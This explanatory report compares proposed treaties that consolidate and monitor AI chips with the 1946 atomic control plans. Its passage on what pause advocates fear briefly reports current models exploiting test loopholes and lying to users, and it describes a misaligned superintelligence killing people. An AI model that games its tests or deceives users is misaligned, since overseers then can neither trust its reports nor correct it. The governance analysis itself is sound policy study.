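# Treaties to consolidate AI chips and their relation to the atomic control plans of 1946

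## What would it mean to consolidate AI chips under a treaty?

Compute consolidation means bringing AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies build and run artificial intelligence, into a limited number of declared facilities so that outsiders can monitor their use. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners who want governments to halt work on superintelligent AI have drafted treaties to do this. The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the later of MIRI's two drafts from that year. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, and each member state would place its clusters of AI chips in declared facilities under monitoring.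 Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

A treaty on AI chips could follow either of two earlier approaches to controlling atomic plants. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the most dangerous ones. Under later treaties, states kept such plants and inspectors checked them.

### AI chips and how to count them

An AI model works by performing enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions. An AI chip can do far more of these in parallel than an ordinary computer processor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In an older report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found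 that developers who used general-purpose processors instead would take far longer and spend orders of magnitude more, which would keep them away from the frontier of the field.

These chips are expensive and few companies can make them. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a chip of this kind draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Epoch AI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty proposes to control AI development mainly through hardware, because software is easy to copy and hard to monitor, while only a few companies can supply the chips.

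Every proposal measures the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion of these operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers.

A single AI chip is far too slow to train a frontier model. According to MIRI, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. One H100 at full speed would need some 320 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand of them would need twelve days, or about three and a half weeks if they spent half their time waiting for data, as chips in large clusters often do. The chips must also exchange results continually, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. Developers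 can train for longer instead of buying more chips, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018. But better chips and methods arrive during a long run, which limits how long developers can usefully train.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's operations per second by those of an H100 and multiply the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Lawyers would have to settle which number length to use for the comparison, because chips run faster on shorter numbers. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits, while Scher and colleagues define the unit at 16. The two methods usually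 give the same ratio, but not for every chip, so a cluster close to a legal limit could be over it by one method and under it by the other. Both methods also rely on the manufacturer's specifications, which can differ from real performance.

Under the MIRI draft, states would have to declare any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, which the draft calls a covered chip cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. The largest single site that Epoch AI had observed by late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus data center, held about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The world's total had passed 15 million by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the proposed threshold is about a millionth of the world's stock.

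### Training and inference

A modern AI model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, and may have trillions of them. Training sets these parameters. A computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this across a vast body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which the parameters stay fixed and the chips calculate an answer to what a user has typed.

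The draft defines training broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including the later rounds of adjustment that developers call post-training or fine-tuning. Writing a prompt for an existing model does not count, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Under the draft, states would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues calculate that someone with 16 H100s would have to run them continuously for about two years to reach that limit, on fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency.

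The same chips can be used for training and inference, which makes it hard to restrict one while allowing the other. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing capacity in 2025 about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. An inspector who counts the chips in a building learns how much training could take place there, but not whether any is taking place. A treaty that switched the chips off would avoid that problem, but it would also end services that around a billion people use. The drafters want to keep those services, so inspectors would have to verify what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

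Inference is not always harmless either. Starting with OpenAI's o-series, some models reach better answers by computing for longer when they are used, so capability depends less on training alone. And if a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, the danger would come from running it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then need controls on inference too, and that these would be more invasive, which is one of their reasons for wanting an early halt.

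### What pause advocates fear and want

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading companies say they intend to. MIRI writes that if anyone builds such a system with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Pause advocates want governments to agree to stop these companies until someone can show that ASI is safe.

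The argument starts with how models are trained. Engineers adjust a model's parameters rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read those numbers to find out why the model acted as it did or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Yet models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and Scher and colleagues point to documented cases in which current models exploited loopholes in their tests or lied to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. A system far more capable than people, with goals that leave no place for human survival, might kill everyone to forestall rivals or as a side effect of something else. Researchers could not then learn from the failure and try again, as they usually do.

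The drafters want a treaty, rather than a decision by each company, because they think no participant can leave the AI race on its own. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They want a halt that covers all countries and could last for decades. It would end when, for example, researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Some people may support the same halt for other reasons, such as concern about mass unemployment or the concentration of power.

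Many experts dispute the size of the risk, as the drafters themselves report. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The majority put the chance lower. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, spoke in the same year of a 20 percent probability of catastrophe. These figures are considered opinions, and there is no past case to check them against.

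MIRI's researchers are much more pessimistic than the typical respondent, but their case for a treaty does not depend on their own estimate. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere insist on strict precautions against far smaller risks. A critic might accept that comparison and still reject the treaty, expecting AI systems to help solve the alignment problem, or society to build defences as it has against other dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that relying on AI systems to solve alignment is a gamble, because the early systems that do the work may be unreliable, and that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence.

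The drafters also list the drawbacks of a halt: forgone benefits, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through verification, and new state powers that governments could abuse. They judge the alternative worse. Someone who puts the risk at one percent, or who doubts that a halt would hold, may well disagree.

### Owning, holding and inspecting

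Suppose factories need a certain chemical to make dye, but anyone who has it can make poison gas in one simple step. Governments agree that nobody may make the gas. They still have to decide what to do about the chemical, and they can choose from three models.

Under ownership, an international agency builds and owns the only plants that make the chemical, and runs them with its own staff. The dye factories buy what they need in a diluted form that can't be used to make poison gas. No private firm has a lawful reason to make the chemical, so finding any other plant that makes it proves a violation.

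Under custody, the factory that bought the chemical still owns it, but the drums are kept in a storeroom with two locks, and the agency holds one of the keys. The factory can use the chemical only when the agency consents. It also counts as custody if the agency stores the drums in its own warehouse. A manager who wants to cheat must break a lock, and the agency should notice at once.

Under safeguards, the factory makes, stores and uses the chemical itself. It declares how much it has, and inspectors weigh the drums, check the weights against the factory's records and look for signs of gas production. This intrudes least on the owner and gives the weakest control over the material. Inspectors can detect a diversion and raise the alarm, but nothing physically prevents one, so much depends on how quickly other governments react.

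Every model has the same ban on gas, but the models differ in how much control the factory keeps over the dangerous stage, the step that must be controlled because it leads directly to the weapon. Real arrangements also mix the models, for instance by putting a second lock on the largest stores and inspecting the rest.

Companies often use AI chips that they do not own. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. A treaty could therefore change who owns the chips without changing who controls their use, or the reverse.

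Proposed chip treaties often refer to one organisation and two earlier treaties. The organisation is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments agreed on its statute in 1956, and it now monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

Most of that work serves the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, while the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises promise not to transfer theirs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but later left and also built them.

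The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans its members from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. Members have declared 97 production facilities and destroyed most of them under verification. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection.

Under these arrangements, states and firms keep their reactors and chemical plants. The MIRI draft appears to do the same for large data centers, which could remain where they are, "under private ownership". But the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into someone else's building, and no owner could transfer a declared chip without the consent of an international body. That consent requirement is closer to the second lock than to the visiting inspector. Does consolidating chips under international monitoring then amount to owning the dangerous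 stage, or is it a prohibition with inspection?

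## What did the atomic control plans of 1946 propose?

The idea that an international body should own the dangerous stage of a technology comes from a report that five Americans wrote in early 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had agreed with Britain and Canada to seek international control of atomic energy. In January the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to draft proposals. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, prepared the American position and gave the detailed study to a board of five consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that produced electricity. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

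Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They first tried to devise a workable system of inspection, but after seven weeks they recommended a different approach. They offered the report as "a place to begin" and left the wording of a treaty to international negotiation.

### Why the board rejected inspection alone

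After Hiroshima, many people wanted to outlaw the atomic bomb and send inspectors to check that nobody was making one. But much of the work of making a bomb is also needed to produce atomic power. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that enrichment plants separate from the common form, or plutonium, which forms from uranium inside a reactor. The reactor's heat can also drive a power station. If a treaty bans only the bomb, a country may still open mines, build reactors and store plutonium, and its neighbours have only its promise not to build a bomb.

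The board asked whether inspectors could close this gap, and consulted experts who had studied the question for the War Department. It concluded that inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to check the instruments and accounts, question employees of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also need to know as much as the operators. If a country's engineers secretly invented a new way to enrich uranium, an inspector unaware of it would not know what kind of factory to look for.

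Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the human problems of inspection. They doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and compared the likely recruits to the agents who had enforced Prohibition. They expected Americans to resent, as much as anyone, having foreigners with special privileges ask questions in their mines and factories and learn industrial secrets. They also expected that someone would eventually bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it, and that this would cause a dispute between governments.

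But the board's main objection was national rivalry. Suppose two hostile countries both run reactors under inspection, and neither wants a bomb. Each knows that the other has plutonium and could divert some of it. The fear that the other will build a bomb first gives each a reason to start a secret programme. More inspectors would not remove that fear, because each country would still have its plants. Competition for uranium would worsen the rivalry, since rich deposits lie in relatively few places. The board unanimously found "no prospect of security" in a ban that relied on inspection and similar police methods.

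This was a prediction, made before anyone had inspected another country's atomic plants, and the figure of 300 was an estimate. The IAEA's later record is mixed. Its inspectors work in plants under national control, an arrangement the board thought hopeless, but North Korea still built a bomb, the kind of failure the board expected.

The board still regarded inspection as vital. It wanted to reduce what inspectors had to find out until the job became manageable.

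### What the Authority would own

A control body would not have to search everywhere for the raw materials of atomic weapons. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more abundant metal, can also yield an atomic explosive, but only with the help of a fairly large amount of uranium. High concentrations of both occur only under special geological conditions. The board expected these facts to hold for at least the next decade or two.

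The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after minor alterations. These problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would carry out all dangerous activities itself. Nations and their citizens could do the rest under licence.

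| Reserved for the Authority | Open to nations and firms under licence |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry |
| Enriching uranium | Running small reactors for research |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Making radioactive materials in small reactors |
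| Research on atomic explosives | Running power reactors on fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs |

Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to own all useful deposits of uranium and thorium or to control them "under effective leasing arrangements". In either case it would do the mining. It would own the refineries and the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as radium through ordinary commercial channels. It would also take over the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and the plutonium reactors at Hanford. It would build similar ones in several countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing those on its soil.

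The licensed activities depended on these plants, because only the Authority would make the fuel. A government that wanted a research reactor would send the Authority its design, receive advice and a licence, and lease the fuel. The Authority would still own the fuel while the user held it, which is almost the reverse of custody. The lease would also give the Authority's staff a right to enter the building, where they could offer advice as engineers while checking that nothing was wrong. The board suggested that if the staff suspected a site they had no right to enter, they take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in.

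The same people would therefore do both inspection and development. The board thought that scientists would join an organisation that was building a new industry, as young people had joined the airlines. It also expected such an organisation to learn about new methods before any cheat did, which was why it wanted the Authority to study atomic explosives too. An Authority that designed its own plants could make cheating easier to detect, for instance by choosing the enrichment method that was simplest to audit, or by not working a mine whose output was hard to measure.

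A drawback was that the Authority would run a large international business inside national economies. If atomic power grew, about half of it would come from the Authority's own plants, and someone would have to decide where to build them and who would get the electricity. Owners of uranium would want compensation. The board called these questions extremely difficult but said it believed practical answers could be found.

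### The danger signal

The most original part of the report is about what an inspector can conclude from what he finds. Suppose a treaty bans bombs but lets nations mine uranium. An inspector who finds a uranium mine learns very little, because the mine is lawful. He must then follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor to find out whether any of it goes into a weapon, and the owner may be trying to deceive him.

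If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else is a violation, whatever its owner intends or tells the inspector. The board wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", and called such a mine a danger signal. The same would be true of a reactor that a nation built for itself, even if it wanted only the electricity. Because a nation would have to mine uranium long before it could build a bomb, other countries would have time to respond.

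Barnard and colleagues admitted that a government could hide a particular plant by camouflaging it or putting it in a remote place. But a country that wanted enough bombs to matter would need a mine, a refinery, reactors or an enrichment plant, and a weapons laboratory, and they thought it should be impossible to hide all of these. The Soviet Union soon gave some reason to doubt this when it started its first reactor in December 1946 without the knowledge of the diplomats who were then negotiating over control. However, the plan would have put international geologists and engineers in the country, and none were working there at the time.

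The danger signal does not require an international body to own anything. If a treaty forbade everyone to run a certain kind of plant, any such plant would be proof of a violation. The board considered forbidding atomic energy altogether and remarked that the incentive to do so "might be very great" if its only use were destruction. It decided against a ban because it wanted the power and the medical advances, and because it thought that attempts to suppress scientific inquiry always fail. International ownership was a way to keep the benefits of the dangerous plants without letting any nation run them. A treaty on AI chips involves a similar choice between having someone continue the dangerous activity for everyone's benefit and banning it for everyone.

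### What Baruch changed

President Truman's government chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American proposal at the Commission's first meeting, on 14 June 1946. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, followed the board on most points. Baruch kept the Authority, the licences for safe activities, the monopoly on explosives research and, in nearly the same words, the danger signal. His best-known addition was a demand for swift punishment that no great power could veto.

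Baruch was less strict about ownership than the board, which had wanted the Authority to own or lease the uranium and do all the mining. He asked only that the Authority bring the world's supplies "under its dominion", and said the "precise pattern of control" would depend on the geology and economics of each kind of deposit. He did not define "dominion". It could mean ownership, but a government or company could also read it as permission to keep a mine and work it under the Authority's supervision.

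Baruch asked that the Authority have complete managerial control of plants that made dangerous quantities of plutonium or uranium-235, and that it own what they produced, but he did not ask that it own the plants. His general formula was "managerial control or ownership", and he wanted to disturb existing private, corporate and state relationships as little as possible. Under this wording, a company could perhaps have kept legal title to an enrichment plant while the Authority ran it and owned its output.

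This changed little about the danger signal for plants, since only the Authority could lawfully run one. But if some national mines were lawful under supervision, an inspector who found one would have to ask whether the Authority had approved it and whether all the ore was going where it should. The board had tried to avoid such questions about lawful operations.

The Commission's majority, which supported the American approach, worked out the details in 1947. Bertrand Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the delegates spent many sessions on who should own uranium still in the ground. They decided that the ore would belong to the state until it was extracted, and then to the international agency. The agency would set mining quotas for each country and license the less dangerous facilities. It would own and manage every facility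 that could readily produce nuclear explosives, which went further than Baruch's wording.

### The Soviet plan to prohibit first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied to Baruch on 19 June. He proposed a convention whose parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Each state would also have six months to pass laws that severely punished violations. He repeated these terms two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). A press report of the original speech, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand), mentions a second proposal, on the control of peaceful uses. But the draft convention did not provide for international inspection, and only the United States had bombs to destroy, about half a dozen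 in mid-1946 according to Goldschmidt.

Other delegates did not believe that a promise would be enough. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report from that July, the Dutch diplomat Eelco van Kleffens listed older bans that had failed, including those on poisoned wells and dum-dum bullets. He also said that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria in war, yet all the major states had kept researching these weapons. Gromyko drew the opposite lesson from the protocol, arguing at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that if nations could agree to ban gas, they could certainly agree to ban something worse. The protocol does not support either argument much. It banned only the use of these weapons, so research did not break it, and it offers no example of states giving up a weapon they already had.

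Gromyko also argued that the ban should come before the control system. He said that "before you control anything you must decide for what purpose", and that the only proper purpose was to prohibit atomic weapons. A control system would take a long time to design, and if the ban had to wait for it, the Americans could keep their bombs for as long as the talks lasted. He thought governments could sign the ban at once and continue to work on control. When his opponents objected that some country might break the ban, he answered that the same was true of every treaty, and that governments signed treaties anyway.

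The American timetable gave him reason to complain. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to begin with a worldwide survey of uranium and to take control of raw materials before doing anything else important. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs later, on a schedule still to be negotiated. Acheson's committee pointed out that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset. The board assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. A Soviet reader could conclude that his country would have to admit foreign geologists at the start, while the Americans would disarm last and might never do so.

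Gromyko also objected to who would be in charge, and in 1948 he described the Baruch Plan as an international trust under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would do as they pleased. This was partly propaganda, since the board had wanted an international staff and a body that answered to the United Nations. But only the United States then had industrial-scale plants and people who knew how to run them. Nine of the Commission's other eleven members also leaned towards the American side, so the Soviet government had good reason to expect to be outvoted in any such body.

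In June 1947, Gromyko put forward a fuller alternative, a week after calling the idea of international ownership and management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Nations would keep their mines and plants but open them to an International Control Commission with its own inspectors. Goldschmidt reprints most of the text. The inspectors would visit periodically, check the accounts, weigh and analyse the materials, and study the production process as far as they needed to. If they suspected a violation of the ban, they could carry out a special investigation. The Commission could then recommend action to the Security Council. One convention would contain the ban, and a second, following from it, would cover control.

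Gromyko's later proposal differed considerably from the draft of June 1946. The day after he presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris that it was a new concession. The proposal is close to the safeguards model.

### The American objection

The Americans agreed that a treaty should ban the bomb, but they did not think a ban was worth much without a system of control. Baruch had said in June that nobody would have faith in a simple renunciation. A telegram of 19 December 1946 (Wilson Center, 1946) sets out the position that the Commission was about to adopt: a convention outlawing atomic weapons was essential, but it had to be part of a wider treaty because on its own it could not ensure that nations used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes or protect those that kept their word.

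The inspections that the Soviet Union proposed in 1947 did not remove this difficulty, because nations would still keep the dangerous plants. The board's case against inspection, written more than a year earlier, applied almost unchanged. A country could lawfully accumulate plutonium, periodic inspectors could miss what happened between visits, and each side would still fear the other's stocks. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko had himself told a committee in July 1946 that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control.

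Both governments also had military reasons for their positions. Goldschmidt explains that the United States was reducing its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to contain the powerful Soviet divisions in Europe, so it wanted to see inside the Soviet Union before it disarmed. The Soviet Union kept the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect itself from American atomic attack, so it would not open its territory while the Americans still had bombs. Each side asked the other to give up its main protection first, which was too risky for either to accept.

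### The vote of December 1946 and the end of the plan

Baruch pushed for a vote. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted its first report, which contained the main American principles, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune reported that Gromyko had again demanded an early ban that morning, and that the adopted text made any such ban part of a comprehensive control treaty. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces the story. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

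The majority went on drafting for most of 1947. By then there were three proposed bodies with similar names, none of which was ever created: the American Atomic Development Authority, the majority's International Control Agency and the Soviet International Control Commission. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1949) lists them separately. According to Goldschmidt, the Americans never thought of carrying out their plan without the Soviet Union, and everyone involved knew that the Soviet Union would not join. Some American officials, including Oppenheimer, had already recommended breaking off the talks. On 17 May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

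The Soviet government later offered to let prohibition and control begin at the same time, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand. This would have met part of the American complaint about the order of the steps, but the Soviet government continued to reject the majority's proposals.

Scholars disagree about why the plan failed, and Hatz (2025) reviews several accounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also mention growing Cold War tension, concern about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer timetable might not have been enough to secure an agreement. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*,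 a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb and tested one less than three years after its first reactor started. Congress also acted without waiting for a treaty, passing a law in July 1946 that cut off atomic collaboration even with Britain, which decided the following January to make its own weapons.

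The powers never agreed, so nobody found out whether an international authority could have run the plants or whether its danger signals would have worked. Governments later adopted something closer to the Soviet proposal of 1947. Goldschmidt finds that proposal very similar to the NPT and compares its inspectors to those of the IAEA. He thinks a universal treaty of this kind, agreed in 1948 when only one country had bombs and its stock was small, could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. The board had argued that such a treaty would break down under rivalry between great powers. The NPT is not a full test of that argument, because it did not require the powers with the largest arsenals to give them up before other countries joined.

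## Which advocates of a pause have proposed to control chips, and how?

Between March 2023 and November 2025, advocates of a pause published a series of plans for controlling AI chips. The plans are easy to confuse because most involve thresholds, registries and inspections. They draw on three designs: capping the size of training runs, tracking chips, and physically consolidating chips.

Under a cap, governments forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set number of operations, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but a company may own as many chips as it likes. Under tracking, authorities keep a record of where the chips are and who owns or rents them. Owners can put their chips anywhere, as long as the record is accurate. Under consolidation, owners must bring their chips to a declared building where inspectors can watch them.

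A cap on training alone depends on the developer's honesty, because outsiders cannot easily see how many operations a training run has used. By tracking chips, authorities can identify which buildings could hold a run above the cap, and consolidating the chips leaves fewer buildings to watch. Most of the plans therefore combine a limit on training with some form of tracking. The general requirement to consolidate chips comes from MIRI's 2025 drafts.

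### From a magazine article to a treaty text

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who had worked on the subject since 2001, did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

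In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would shut down the large chip clusters that companies use to train models, and would track chips so that nobody could build new clusters in secret. They would also enforce the ban on countries that had not agreed to it, if necessary by destroying a rogue data center. He considered this more important than avoiding a nuclear conflict.

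*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* came up at a White House press briefing, and its call for force drew most of the criticism. One reader of a repost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Yudkowsky wanted governments to commit in advance to strikes even on nuclear powers, and took this as a warning against moral reasoning that justifies extreme acts by their expected results. The article only sketched a plan for chips and proposed no agency to track them. It was also harsher on existing hardware than any later proposal, since a company whose cluster had been shut down could not use it even to run old models.

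In November 2023, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil put a ban into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Under their treaty, anyone who develops or uses a system above 10²¹ FLOP must show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and rules on information security. States must prohibit both the military and civilians from developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP, so on a literal reading the treaty would have made it illegal to run. The treaty separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however few operations they need.

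The treaty requires much less of chip owners. Each state reports the amount and location of its "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the text does not define "large". The reports must allow outsiders to verify the declared sites and detect secret ones. States promise only to negotiate later over an agency and over investigations by independent evaluators. Owners who respect the cap do not have to move their chips or switch them off.

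The definitions also contain a loophole. Miotti counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers of large models do most of their training on shorter ones, so a company could have argued that few of its operations counted. MIRI's later drafters count operations either in the format the developer uses or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### One laboratory for everyone

In October 2023, a month before the compute-cap treaty, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution similar to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. It would be an international laboratory, the only one in the world that could lawfully develop advanced AI. Everyone else would be subject to a moratorium, which the paper suggested should start at 10²⁴ FLOP.

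Cloud companies, which already record how much computing their customers use, would refuse to run anything larger. Member states would also create a directory of chips and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-member countries. The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its staff would work in separate groups under strict background checks. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on to more capable models only after proving these safe. Member states would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expected to begin with scientific tools. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, proposed both the same laboratory and a global compute cap.

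Tolga Bilge, who drafted a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation in 2023, also proposed a joint laboratory. It would train models using more than 10²³ FLOP of compute, but even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Critics object that an exempt laboratory undermines the ban. If a training run is too dangerous for a company because nobody knows how to control the resulting model, it is just as dangerous when an international staff does it. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The laboratory's discoveries could also spread. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves warn that if its staff found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, someone outside could use the method to make the largest models far more powerful.

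They reply that the laboratory would stop work whenever its staff could not prove a system safe. But they admit that there is little evidence yet for the safer kinds of AI it would try to build, so it might have to stop almost at once or lower its standard of proof. The laboratory would be politically useful, because it would give countries with no AI industry a reason to join and give researchers a lawful place to work.

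In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compared these plans and chose not to exempt an international institute from their own treaty. MIRI's researchers reject a joint project now, but the conditions they suggest for ending the halt include a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution. The advocates therefore disagree partly about whether such a laboratory should open at the start of a ban or near its end.

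### Conditional limits and the Pause Button

By 2024 Miotti and Bilge were writing for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. That year, with Dave Kasten and James Newport, they published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its phases are to prevent a rogue superintelligence, then build a stable international system, and finally have scientists develop powerful AI that people can control. Its summary sets goals for governments rather than rules for hardware. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the plan recommends measuring danger by the size of the training run rather than the number of parameters, because authorities can monitor the size of the run more easily.

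Scholefield and Barten worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, another campaign group. In March 2025 they and Samuel Martin proposed a conditional treaty. A developer could exceed the threshold but would have to submit to audits by government AI safety institutes, which would test the model during training. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set the threshold. Earlier authors had suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while an American executive order of 2023 required reports only above 10²⁶.

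Under this treaty, owners would keep their chips where they are, and cloud companies would identify their large customers and report how much computing each one used. Authorities would track shipments of chips through customs and financial records, look for data centers by their electricity use, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method and devices built into the chips the least feasible.

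A conditional treaty works only if the tests can find the danger, and testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the bodies that would do the testing, has written that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this. Because of this weakness, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments should rely on a fixed compute threshold and use tests mainly to decide when to lower it. But a fixed threshold stops harmless large models as well as harmful ones.

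Al Ramiah and colleagues first published their plan, the Compute Pause Button, in June 2025. Most of them were independent researchers, and one, Joep Meindertsma, came from the campaign group PauseAI. They took most of their mechanisms from a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. Chipmakers would register each new chip and give it an unforgeable identifier. Authorities would then record every owner, move and declared use. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this a "chain of custody", though owners would keep their chips. The plan would also limit world production of powerful chips, much as American authorities set yearly quotas for controlled drugs.

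The most novel part of the plan would build the limit into the chip. Under offline licensing, which needs no internet connection, each chip receives a budget of operations and stops, or slows severely, when it has used them up. The owner must then ask an authority for a new licence. An H100 with a budget of 10²¹ operations could run at full speed for about twelve days. The authority could refuse to renew the licence if the chip had moved to a forbidden country or if governments had agreed on a general pause.

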